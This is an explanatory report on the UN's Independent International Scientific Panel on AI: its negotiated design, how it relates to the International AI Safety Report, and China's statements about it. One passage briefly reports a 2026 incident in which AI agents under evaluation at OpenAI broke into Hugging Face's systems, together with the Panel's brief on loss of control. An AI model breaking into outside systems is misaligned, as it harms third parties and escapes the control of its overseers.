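# China's support for the UN scientific panel on AI

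## What is the UN scientific panel on AI, and how does it differ from the International AI Safety Report?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence for UN member states. The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Panel cannot make rules. Its members review existing research, write an annual report on the state of the evidence, and present it at an annual UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). The Panel does not cover military AI.

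The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is an older expert synthesis of research on the risks of advanced AI, and it covers some of the same ground as the Panel. It grew out of a summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. China takes part in both. It has a seat on the Safety Report's advisory panel, it voted for the Panel's members in February 2026, and two of those 40 members are Chinese nationals.

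### From an advisory body to a resolution

The High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a UN panel. Secretary-General António Guterres had convened the body for 12 months from 26 October 2023 to work out how governments might cooperate on AI. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to a UN (2024) press release.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation in existing AI governance. To assess representation, the body looked at seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and a statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were party to none. Including the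 G7 statement makes the first figure a little unfair, since no country outside the G7 could have joined it, but does not affect the second.

The first of the advisory body's seven recommendations was a scientific panel. Its members cited as precedents the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and the UN committee that does similar work on atomic radiation. They wanted the panel to publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for development, and additional reports when new risks emerged. The second recommendation was a twice-yearly policy dialogue that would discuss the panel's reports, much as UN climate conferences discuss the IPCC's findings.

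Governments took up both ideas within days. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact's AI provisions, which appear in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, commit member states to a panel "with balanced geographic representation" and to a global dialogue. Member states left the details to a negotiation led by one developed and one developing country. Spain and Costa Rica led it, and the Assembly adopted their text by consensus in August 2025.

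The final text provides for less than the advisory body proposed. The quarterly digests became thematic briefs, which the Panel writes when it sees a need, and the twice-yearly dialogue became a single meeting of at most two days. The advisory body had also wanted the Panel to partner with research efforts at other institutions, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a grouping of mostly rich countries. The Compact kept a version of this in a phrase about drawing on existing national, regional and international initiatives. Resolution 79/325 has only a line letting the Panel consult outside experts informally, and does not mention the Safety Report.

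### The Panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the text of resolution 79/325, sets three-year terms for the panel's members, who serve in a personal capacity and speak for no government, company or institution. They must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. This means the report should be useful to policymakers without recommending what governments should do. The co-chairs may also brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear the views of member states.

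The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to run an open call and recommend 40 candidates. The criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and geographic and gender balance, with "due consideration" for candidates nominated by governments. State nomination is therefore a factor in selection but not a requirement. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and must keep those disclosures current if they join.

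The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates as a single list by 117 votes to 2, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a notice from UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against the list, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Panel therefore began work without the support of the United States, whose companies build many of the most capable AI systems, although two American academics sit on it.

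At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Assembly had required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

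The Panel had about four months to produce something for the first Global Dialogue. Bengio told the Assembly on 19 June 2026 that this was too little time for a comprehensive report, so the Panel had settled on a preliminary one and would publish its first full annual report in 2027, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026. It covers seven domains, including the science of AI, economic effects, human rights, child safety and governance, and its central warning is that safeguards are falling behind capabilities.

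No government had to accept that text before publication, which is the sharpest break with the climate model that the advisory body had in mind. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help to frame the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, whereas the Panel has a year. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from the ITU and from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The secretariat supplies logistics and other support on request, but neither it nor any other part of the UN reviews or approves the findings.

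Governments keep some influence over the Panel's future. It must run within existing UN resources plus voluntary contributions, which donors have to disclose. In June, Bengio asked member states to keep paying for in-person meetings. The Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. That would be in the middle of the first members' term, which runs until 11 February 2029.

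### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss what to do about AI. The Panel is meant to supply the evidence for these meetings, and its report is on their agenda. The Assembly listed seven topics for discussion, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models, and capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Developing countries care a great deal about capacity-building, and China's statements at the UN show that it does too.

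The Global Dialogue has no power to regulate. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, an explainer from a digital-rights organisation, describes it as a discussion forum whose outputs are summaries by its co-chairs. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second session, in New York in May 2027, matters more because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Those will feed into the Assembly's review of the Compact. States could therefore use a finding in the Panel's 2027 report in a negotiation within months.

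### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report, by contrast, originated at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead the work. The reasoning was similar to the UN's. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), a think tank in Washington, argued in a paper on the project that experience with problems such as climate change shows that a shared, science-based picture is an important first step towards collective action.

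An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first full edition, followed in January 2025, and the second came out in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Like the Panel, the report does not recommend policies.

The scientists have editorial control. The rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the Chair the final say over scope, the choice of writers and wording. Each invited nation nominated one representative to an Expert Advisory Panel, and these nominees commented on drafts. The Chair had to seek consensus among them but made the decision if there was none, and a nominee who still disagreed could have that view noted in a footnote or appendix.

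The 2026 edition largely keeps that arrangement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that a writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the content and that an advisory panel gave only technical feedback. The panel's members were nominated by 29 countries, including China, and by the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The UK government's July 2025 membership notice for the *International AI Safety Report* included a US nominee, but the 2026 list does not.

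The second edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and effects on jobs and personal autonomy. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. In his foreword, Bengio gave the existence of the Panel as one reason, writing that a narrower scope would make the Safety Report complement the UN's work.

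### Where the two overlap and where they part

In practice, the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI overlaps with the Safety Report. The Panel announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its subject was loss of control, when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and the Safety Report has a chapter on the same subject. Both now cover frontier risk, the severe harm that the most capable systems could cause through misuse or loss of human control, but the Panel also writes about schools, farming and culture.

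They also share people. Besides Bengio, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the Report's 2026 edition. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the same advisory panel.

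The Panel and the Safety Report differ more in their institutional basis. The Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, while the Safety Report depends on a series of summits. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-wrote, that series still relies on informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. Britain has said it will provide the Safety Report's own secretariat until participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

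A government picks its own representative to the Safety Report, but that person only comments on a text that others write. For the Panel, a government can only nominate candidates, who compete with thousands of others, but those selected help draft the findings and have to agree to them. On paper, then, a government has less control over who joins the Panel, but a nominee who is selected has more influence over the findings than a Safety Report representative does.

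This raises the question of whether Beijing sees the Panel as a rival or a complement to the Safety Report, which began as a British project. Statements by Chinese officials are the best evidence of its policy, and articles by Chinese scholars and news media are weaker evidence. A second question is whether a government's role in choosing experts can change what a scientific body finds. The answer has to be inferred mostly from the Panel's procedures and the record of other international bodies.

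## What did China and the developing countries ask for when the panel was designed?

Negotiations over the Panel's design ran from January to August 2025. Developing countries initially wanted governments to help run the Panel, as they do the IPCC, but the final design lets governments address it without directing it. China negotiated alongside them as a partner of their negotiating group, which issues joint statements as the Group of 77 and China (the bloc). Most of the record of China's preferences in those months comes from the bloc rather than from Chinese officials speaking for Beijing.

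The President of the General Assembly put two ambassadors in charge of the talks, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain. As co-facilitators, they consulted delegations, then wrote and revised drafts, seeking a text that nobody would block. According to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), delegations met three times before the zero draft, then read it five times and the first revision three times.

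Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, wrote that civil society, universities and companies were invited to only two sessions of the talks on the panel, each a couple of hours long, and that governments held the rest in private. The evidence of what countries asked for therefore consists of the drafts, the statements that delegations published and what participants have said since.

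### The bloc's four statements

Iraq's delegation delivered the Group of 77's statements, and Kenya's represented the group in the negotiations. On 17 January the Group of 77 (2025) set out themes more than demands. Its main concern was the digital divide, the gap between countries in connectivity, infrastructure and skills. It wanted the Panel to help member states use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and it wanted "fair" rules. It did not yet propose who should sit on the Panel or who should nominate them. It already wanted the Global Dialogue to have a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the outcome.

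On 19 February 2025, the Group of 77 proposed a detailed plan for a panel structured like the IPCC. A plenary of government representatives would sit at the top. Member states would elect a bureau to lead the Panel, with seats spread fairly across regions. Independent scientists would serve in working groups below, and there would also be a steering committee. The scientists would go through a nomination and review process similar to the IPCC's, in which governments and observer organisations put forward authors.

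The bloc also proposed subjects for the Panel to study. It listed five under opportunities, including AI for the development goals, a survey of current capabilities and efforts to close digital divides. Under governance it listed gaps in existing rules and areas for international cooperation, and under risks it listed only "potential risks of emerging systems". The list shows that the bloc was most interested in opportunities, but not that it was indifferent to risk, since the list was explicitly incomplete and the bloc wanted every annual report to cover risks. The bloc also wanted the Panel to be able to commission new studies where research was thin, particularly on developing countries.

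Nine days later the co-facilitators circulated the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of what they had heard. It described a panel of independent experts, with an open nomination process supervised by a selection committee. On 14 March 2025 the Group of 77 replied that it "strongly rejects" such a committee. The Group considered it unnecessary because its own plan called for states to nominate and elect the bureau, and for scientists to be chosen according to agreed criteria.

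The bloc defended its structure for the Panel as "a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility". It also asked that the Panel keep its focus on sustainable development and offer fellowships or training to people from the global South, and that all member states be able to see who funded it. The bloc saw no need for a high-level review of the Panel. This fits its later call for continuity, since a review gives opponents a chance to close a body down.

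On 26 August 2025, the day of adoption, the Group of 77 no longer mentioned an elected bureau or the IPCC. It joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility "should not be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". Capacity-building came first among these. The others were "meaningful participation in nomination processes", a clear outcome for the Global Dialogue, and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework. The group also wanted the Panel to take full account of AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications.

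### From the zero draft to the resolution

The rules on membership changed in almost every draft.

| Text (2025) | Who chooses the members | Nominations and limits | Governments' link to the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Open nominations under a selection committee | Scientific merit, impartiality, geographic and gender balance | No body of governments; the Global Dialogue can suggest topics |
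| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | States, stakeholders and an expert network nominate the 20; regional groups share the 40 seats equally | Election of the 40 advisers |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 members | States nominate half the committee; Secretary-General appoints the other half | A Plenary on AI, meeting twice a year |
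| Revision 2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends a closed list of 40; Assembly appoints | "Due consideration" to state nominations and others | One Assembly session a year with the Panel |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Secretary-General recommends 40; Assembly appoints | Same phrase; at most two per nationality; no UN employees | Up to two sessions a year |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As in revision 3 | No "due consideration"; at most two per affiliation; attention to candidacies from developing countries; no UN employees | Up to two sessions a year |
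| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As in revision 3 | "Due consideration" to state nominations only; at most two per nationality or affiliation; attention to candidacies from developing countries; no UN employees | Up to two sessions a year |

The zero draft, reproduced in a clause-by-clause response by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), would have had governments elect a 40-member committee through the General Assembly, with eight seats for each of the five regional groups. The African, Asia-Pacific, and Latin American and Caribbean groups, where most developing countries sit, would have held 24 of the seats. But this committee would only have contributed to the panel's work. A second committee of 20 experts, chosen by the Secretary-General without a vote by governments, would have defined the research areas, appointed the heads of working groups and overseen every output.

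The first revision came closer to the bloc's model than any other draft. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary from a civil society project that followed the talks, describes a single panel of 40 and two new bodies. A Plenary on AI, a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would discuss the Panel's work and give it input. An Independent Appointment Committee would choose the experts, and the Plenary would elect half of the committee's members from states' nominees. The bloc had rejected a selection committee in March, but the elements paper had not specified who would sit on that one.

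The co-facilitators removed both bodies less than three weeks later, in the second revision of the draft, and gave the choice of candidates to the Secretary-General (CADE, *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). They also added the word "non-prescriptive" to the description of the Panel's report. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that they had built the text from states' edits and from "bridging proposals" where states disagreed. The new clause on membership asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration to nominations submitted by Member States and other nominations", so a nomination from a university or a company would have had the same standing as one from a government.

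Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported on 17 June that the bloc could not support the draft and wanted more help for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies and laws. Global Partners Digital had the opposite complaint, that the appointment process was "more state-centric" than before, and it asked governments to restore a broader role for stakeholders. Both complaints had some basis, since the bloc had lost its plenary and its share of the appointment committee, and civil society had lost a committee that would have stood between governments and the final choice.

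In the third revision, the co-facilitators kept the "due consideration" clause and added the limit of two members per nationality. They also let the Assembly hold two sessions a year with the Panel instead of one and lengthened the passage on capacity-building, bringing the text closer to the bloc's stated priorities.

The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July, the fourth revision, moved the other way on nominations. It dropped the "due consideration" phrase and instead had the Secretary-General take into account candidacies from countries at varying levels of technological development, "including from developing countries". The new wording protected developing-country experts but no longer mentioned their governments, and a scientist in Nairobi or Dhaka can be a candidate from a developing country without the government's backing. The draft also replaced the nationality limit with a limit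 of two per affiliation, so a country with many strong universities and companies could have won many seats.

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández called this the final draft and put it under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. They did not explain the deletion in their letter. The procedure evidently failed, because *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a repost of the UN's own page on the talks, lists a fifth revision dated 1 August. At least one delegation presumably objected, but the published letters do not identify it.

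The text that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August requires the Secretary-General to choose panel members "with due consideration to nominations from Member States". It restores the nationality limit alongside the affiliation limit, but not the words "and other nominations". Anyone can still answer the open call, but government nominations are now the only kind the resolution specifically mentions. The bloc probably pushed for this, since it listed participation in nominations among its priorities that day, but no public document records who proposed the change.

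The clause does not specify how much weight the Secretary-General must give a government's nomination, and it does not require the UN to publish which candidates governments had nominated.

### How much control did the bloc want?

Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for the bloc, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel "administrative and governance guidance". They also wanted more involvement in nominating experts. The global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence", but there was wide agreement on protecting the Panel from large technology companies. Governments could not settle detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency".

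Oweke's account is valuable because he was in the talks, but he was also a party to the dispute. He describes milder demands than those in the bloc's papers from February and March. The bloc had asked for a plenary of governments above the scientists and a leadership elected by states, which would have been more than a tenuous link. The simplest explanation is that the bloc scaled back its demands as the talks went on and that he is describing its later position.

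Iran's statement on the day of adoption supports this reading. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), Iran's delegate complained that the main requests in a letter from the bloc had been "largely disregarded". The delegate named four requests, none of them for an elected bureau: a plenary mechanism through which governments could engage with the Panel, a central role for member states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Global Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for developing countries.

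The bloc did not ask for government approval of the Panel's summaries in any of its four statements. A plenary need not have that power, but the IPCC's does, and the bloc had named the IPCC as its model. Opponents therefore had reason to worry that a plenary set up to give administrative guidance would later claim a say over the text.

The bloc also had a serious argument for involving governments. Governments are more likely to act on findings if they trust the body that produced them, and Oweke warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments can become irrelevant to policy. An open call alone also tends to favour researchers with long publication lists and well-known employers, who are concentrated in rich countries. However, a regional quota could have dealt with that imbalance without giving any government a say over which individuals were chosen.

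On the other side, Denmark spoke for the European Union when the Assembly adopted the text. It said that the Panel's scientific independence had been a priority from the beginning and that the EU was "not entirely satisfied" with the result. The British delegate said that the limit of two members per nationality "does not create national entitlements or country slots" and gives no delegation a role in designating members. Britain probably said this because it expected some governments to read the clause that way.

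### What China said in its own name

The only public record of China's national position on the design is its statement to the same meeting. Its delegate supported the bloc's statement and welcomed both new bodies, which China hoped would start work soon. The delegate said China had consistently supported a leading role for the UN in global AI governance. The delegate also promoted China's own initiatives, including a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published on 26 July, between the fourth revision and the vote.

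The delegate did not mention nominations, the selection of members, a plenary or any form of government guidance. Only the bloc's view on these points is on record. China did formally endorse the bloc's closing statement, which called for "meaningful participation in nomination processes" and a strong intergovernmental framework. The February and March proposals also carried the name of the Group of 77 and China, so Beijing at least did not disown them.

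The IPCC-style plan cannot be treated as China's own, because joint positions are compromises among more than 130 governments. In March the bloc told the co-facilitators that it was "still having internal discussions" about the secretariat. China may have pushed for the plenary or just gone along with it. Iran told the Assembly that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of member states". Rahimi-Midani writes that others quietly shared this view but does not name them, and China's public statements that day did not go so far.

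### Who gained from the compromise

The bloc did not get most of the structure it had asked for in its February plan. The Panel has no plenary of governments, and its members elect their own leaders. It also has no mandate to commission studies, a restriction that the ICC had sought in its comments on the zero draft. The fellowships were reduced to an appeal for donors to pay for travel. The bloc had also hoped for a clear outcome from the Global Dialogue, but successive drafts weakened it. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) shows that the outcome was a General Assembly resolution on AI governance in the third revision, a negotiated declaration in the fourth, and "common understandings" in the final text. The United States told the Assembly that even these understandings were unnecessary.

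The bloc made smaller gains. It won the nomination clause and a paragraph linking the Panel's work to capacity-building across the UN system. The review of the Panel's future, which was mandatory in the second revision, also became optional in the resolution. With 40 seats and at most two per nationality, the members must come from at least 20 countries, which helps small states more than large ones.

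European governments and Britain got most of what they wanted on independence, since no government body stands between the experts and their report. The Secretary-General gained the most formal power. Under the zero draft he would have appointed 20 of 60 people, and under the resolution he proposes all 40. The Assembly appoints them, but the resolution has no procedure for replacing a name on his list. Companies and civil society groups lost the most on nominations, because the final text dropped the standing they had briefly shared with governments.

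The result was mixed for China. The nationality limit caps every country at two seats, while the fourth revision would have left room for more Chinese members. But the nomination clause favours governments organised enough to find and nominate strong candidates, and China is well placed to do that. The first Panel has two Chinese members, the most the limit allows.

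## What has China said and done for the panel, and what does it want from it?

After the General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025, Chinese officials began to address it directly as well as through the bloc. They have supported it whenever they have mentioned it, and nearly all their public requests concern development. They want the Panel to centre its work on capacity-building and to give advice that poorer countries can use. They have also warned in other settings that AI could escape human control, but they do not appear to have asked the Panel to study the problem.

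### From the Action Plan to the first appointments

The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out in July 2025, a month before the Panel existed. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opens by presenting AI as an international public good that brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with opportunities. *Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)* (2025), from the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, includes among its aims delivering on the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact. The Compact contained the promise to set up the Panel. The plan's opening calls for safe and controllable AI but does not single out the most capable systems.

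Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, gave a fuller response at the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), he called the two new bodies "important platforms" for communication and consensus among nations. He set out five principles for AI governance: sovereign equality, international law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action. None contained a request for the Panel. Ma did not mention frontier risk either. The dangers he named were political: governments stretching the concept of national security too far and AI becoming "an instrument of hegemony". Both are standard Chinese complaints about American technology policy.

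China made its first specific requests on 12 February 2026, after the Assembly had appointed the Panel's 40 members. The Chinese delegate urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The delegate also wanted the Panel's working methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries in different regions and at different stages of development. The UN's summary doesn't mention China raising risk, but it gives the statement only two sentences, so this is weak evidence that the delegate didn't raise it.

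Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN in New York, brought up the Panel again on 5 May 2026, when he spoke to the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a group of UN delegations that China and Zambia lead. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, said that the group should "advance" the Panel and the Global Dialogue "to foster broad consensus and deliver practical outcomes". Those goals are reasonable for the Global Dialogue but odd for a scientific body, whose members have to report what the evidence shows whether or not governments agree. Fu did not mention frontier risk.

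### The requests of June 2026

China's most detailed public statement about the Panel's work came on 19 June 2026, when Bengio and Ressa briefed the Assembly. The Chinese delegate spoke for about two and a half of the three minutes given to each national delegation, according to the automatic transcript from UN Transcripts. The delegate endorsed the bloc's statement, praised the Panel for working quickly, supported its "independence, objectivity, and professionalism", and then made three sets of requests.

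The delegate first addressed the global South, saying China wanted international cooperation on capacity-building to be "a core agenda item", so that countries would share AI knowledge and release AI technology as open source, which lets others run and modify it. The delegate also warned against an "AI Iron curtain" and called for protecting "the diversity of civilizations".

Open-source models can help poorer countries, since a university or ministry can adapt one without paying a foreign company for each use. China is also strong in these models, so a Panel finding that they narrow the digital divide would help Chinese developers as well as countries with little computing power. A fair assessment would also have to mention that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. The phrase about civilizations is harder to interpret. It could mean better support for neglected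 languages, which the Panel does cover, or a warning against judging every society's use of AI by the same standards.

China next asked for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations. The delegate wanted the Panel to identify best practices in international cooperation and to give developing countries "a scientific pathway and pragmatic recommendations for AI development". This goes beyond the Panel's non-prescriptive mandate. About an hour earlier, Bengio had told delegates that the Panel does not make recommendations. If it did, he said, governments would quickly politicise it and its members would struggle to stick to the evidence. The Chinese delegate was probably reading a prepared text.

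Other countries also asked for this. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and the Philippines, Kenya and Brazil also expected recommendations of some kind. India endorsed the bloc's statement but then asked the Panel to avoid "policy prescription", another sign that a country can support a joint statement without agreeing with all of it. Ressa told delegates that recommending policies was their job, but moments later said "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies".

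The Panel could meet part of China's request without breaking its rules. It could review training programmes, shared computing centres or open-source projects and report which ones had worked, for whom and at what cost, but it could not tell governments to fund them. China runs such programmes, so it would gain more from a recommendation to expand them than from a finding that some had worked.

Finally, the delegate asked for "scientific neutrality" and for the Panel to be open and transparent, to "actively interact with member states" and to coordinate with the Global Dialogue. The word "neutrality" is weak evidence that China wants the Panel to avoid criticising particular governments, because France used the same word that day when it called for independence from "power and money", and Russia asked for a politically neutral text. The call for interaction with governments echoes the bloc's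 position during the negotiations. It is also compatible with the resolution, which lets the co-chairs hear the Assembly's views.

The word "risk" does not appear in the transcript of China's own statement, but it does appear in the bloc's statement, which China endorsed and which described the Panel's task as assessing risks, opportunities and governance. Several other countries raised the dangers of advanced AI in their own statements. Algeria cited expert warnings about systems becoming "too powerful and too autonomous". Russia asked how people could keep oversight of AI given recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. India wanted equal attention to benefits and said that risks deserved rigorous examination. China did not ask the Panel to play down risk, nor did it use its speaking time to ask for more work on it.

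### From Geneva to the Security Council

At the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke in a session on AI divides. He wanted governments to focus on capacity-building and said that digital sovereignty meant choosing AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In that summary, he mentions neither the Panel nor frontier risk. The session's theme partly explains these omissions, but the Panel's report was supposed to inform the Dialogue.

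Later that month, China Daily (2026) quoted Fu promising to consult other countries on the future of AI governance through "the broad platform of the United Nations".

Chinese officials spoke much more about risk in September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called over one weekend for AI companies to slow down. On Monday 14 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. Guo may have had that argument in mind, so his reply was not necessarily a dismissal of the risks, although it sounds like one on its own.

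The next day a journalist asked him how China assessed the risks. Guo said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He also pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released on the Monday with an updated classification of risks. His answer comes close to the Panel's subject of loss of control. In Xinhua's report, Guo spoke of the UN's role in general but did not mention the Panel.

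Fu addressed the Security Council on AI twice that autumn. On 23 September he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI's "inherent and derived risks", meaning dangers in the technology itself and those that follow from its use. He also wanted a global governance framework with broad consensus to take shape soon. Xinhua's Chinese-language report *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) does not mention the Panel.

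His second speech came a day after Guterres spoke at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. There the Secretary-General urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He repeated the call at the Security Council on 24 November and told governments to use the Panel and the Global Dialogue to build cooperation. He said this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

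Fu spoke in the same debate, and his speech is the closest thing to a Chinese reply. He said that AI must always remain under human control and that safety and controllability were a bottom line. He supported a governance framework and standards with "broad consensus", and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing new technology. In the fuller Chinese account, Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), he does not mention the Panel or the one-year deadline, or address independent oversight. China thus seems to accept the idea of a framework without accepting Guterres's timetable or his proposed use of the Panel. Insisting on broad consensus also lets any large state, including the United States, slow the process.

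Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), the shorter English version, omits Fu's passages on human control and inherent risks but keeps his criticism of technological barriers and bloc confrontation. Anyone who followed only the English coverage would underestimate how much he said about safety.

The setting explains part of the pattern. The Security Council deals with threats to peace, so speakers there naturally discuss danger, while a General Assembly briefing on the Panel tends to attract requests about development. But Guterres connected the Panel with frontier risk in the Security Council, and Fu had the chance to do the same.

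### What "main channel" means

Most of these speeches say the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance, a phrase Chinese officials use whenever they discuss the subject. Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026) reports that Li Song, the Chinese envoy in Vienna, repeated it in April 2026 at an event on AI and low-carbon energy. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Sun Xiaobo, its coordinator for AI affairs, used "primary channel" in Xi'an in August.

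Jiang Tianjiao (江天骄) and Jiang Junji (姜珺吉), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, try to define the phrase "main channel" in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* (2026). They trace it to President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which supported talks on an international AI governance body within the UN framework. Officials then adopted the phrase, and China wrote it into the Shanghai Declaration of 2024 and the Action Plan of 2025. In the scholars' reading, the UN's task is to connect separate bodies, align their norms and protect the public interest, with the cooperation of states, companies and other institutions. This does not give the UN exclusive authority, and it leaves it with less power than a regulator but a broader job than a coordinator.

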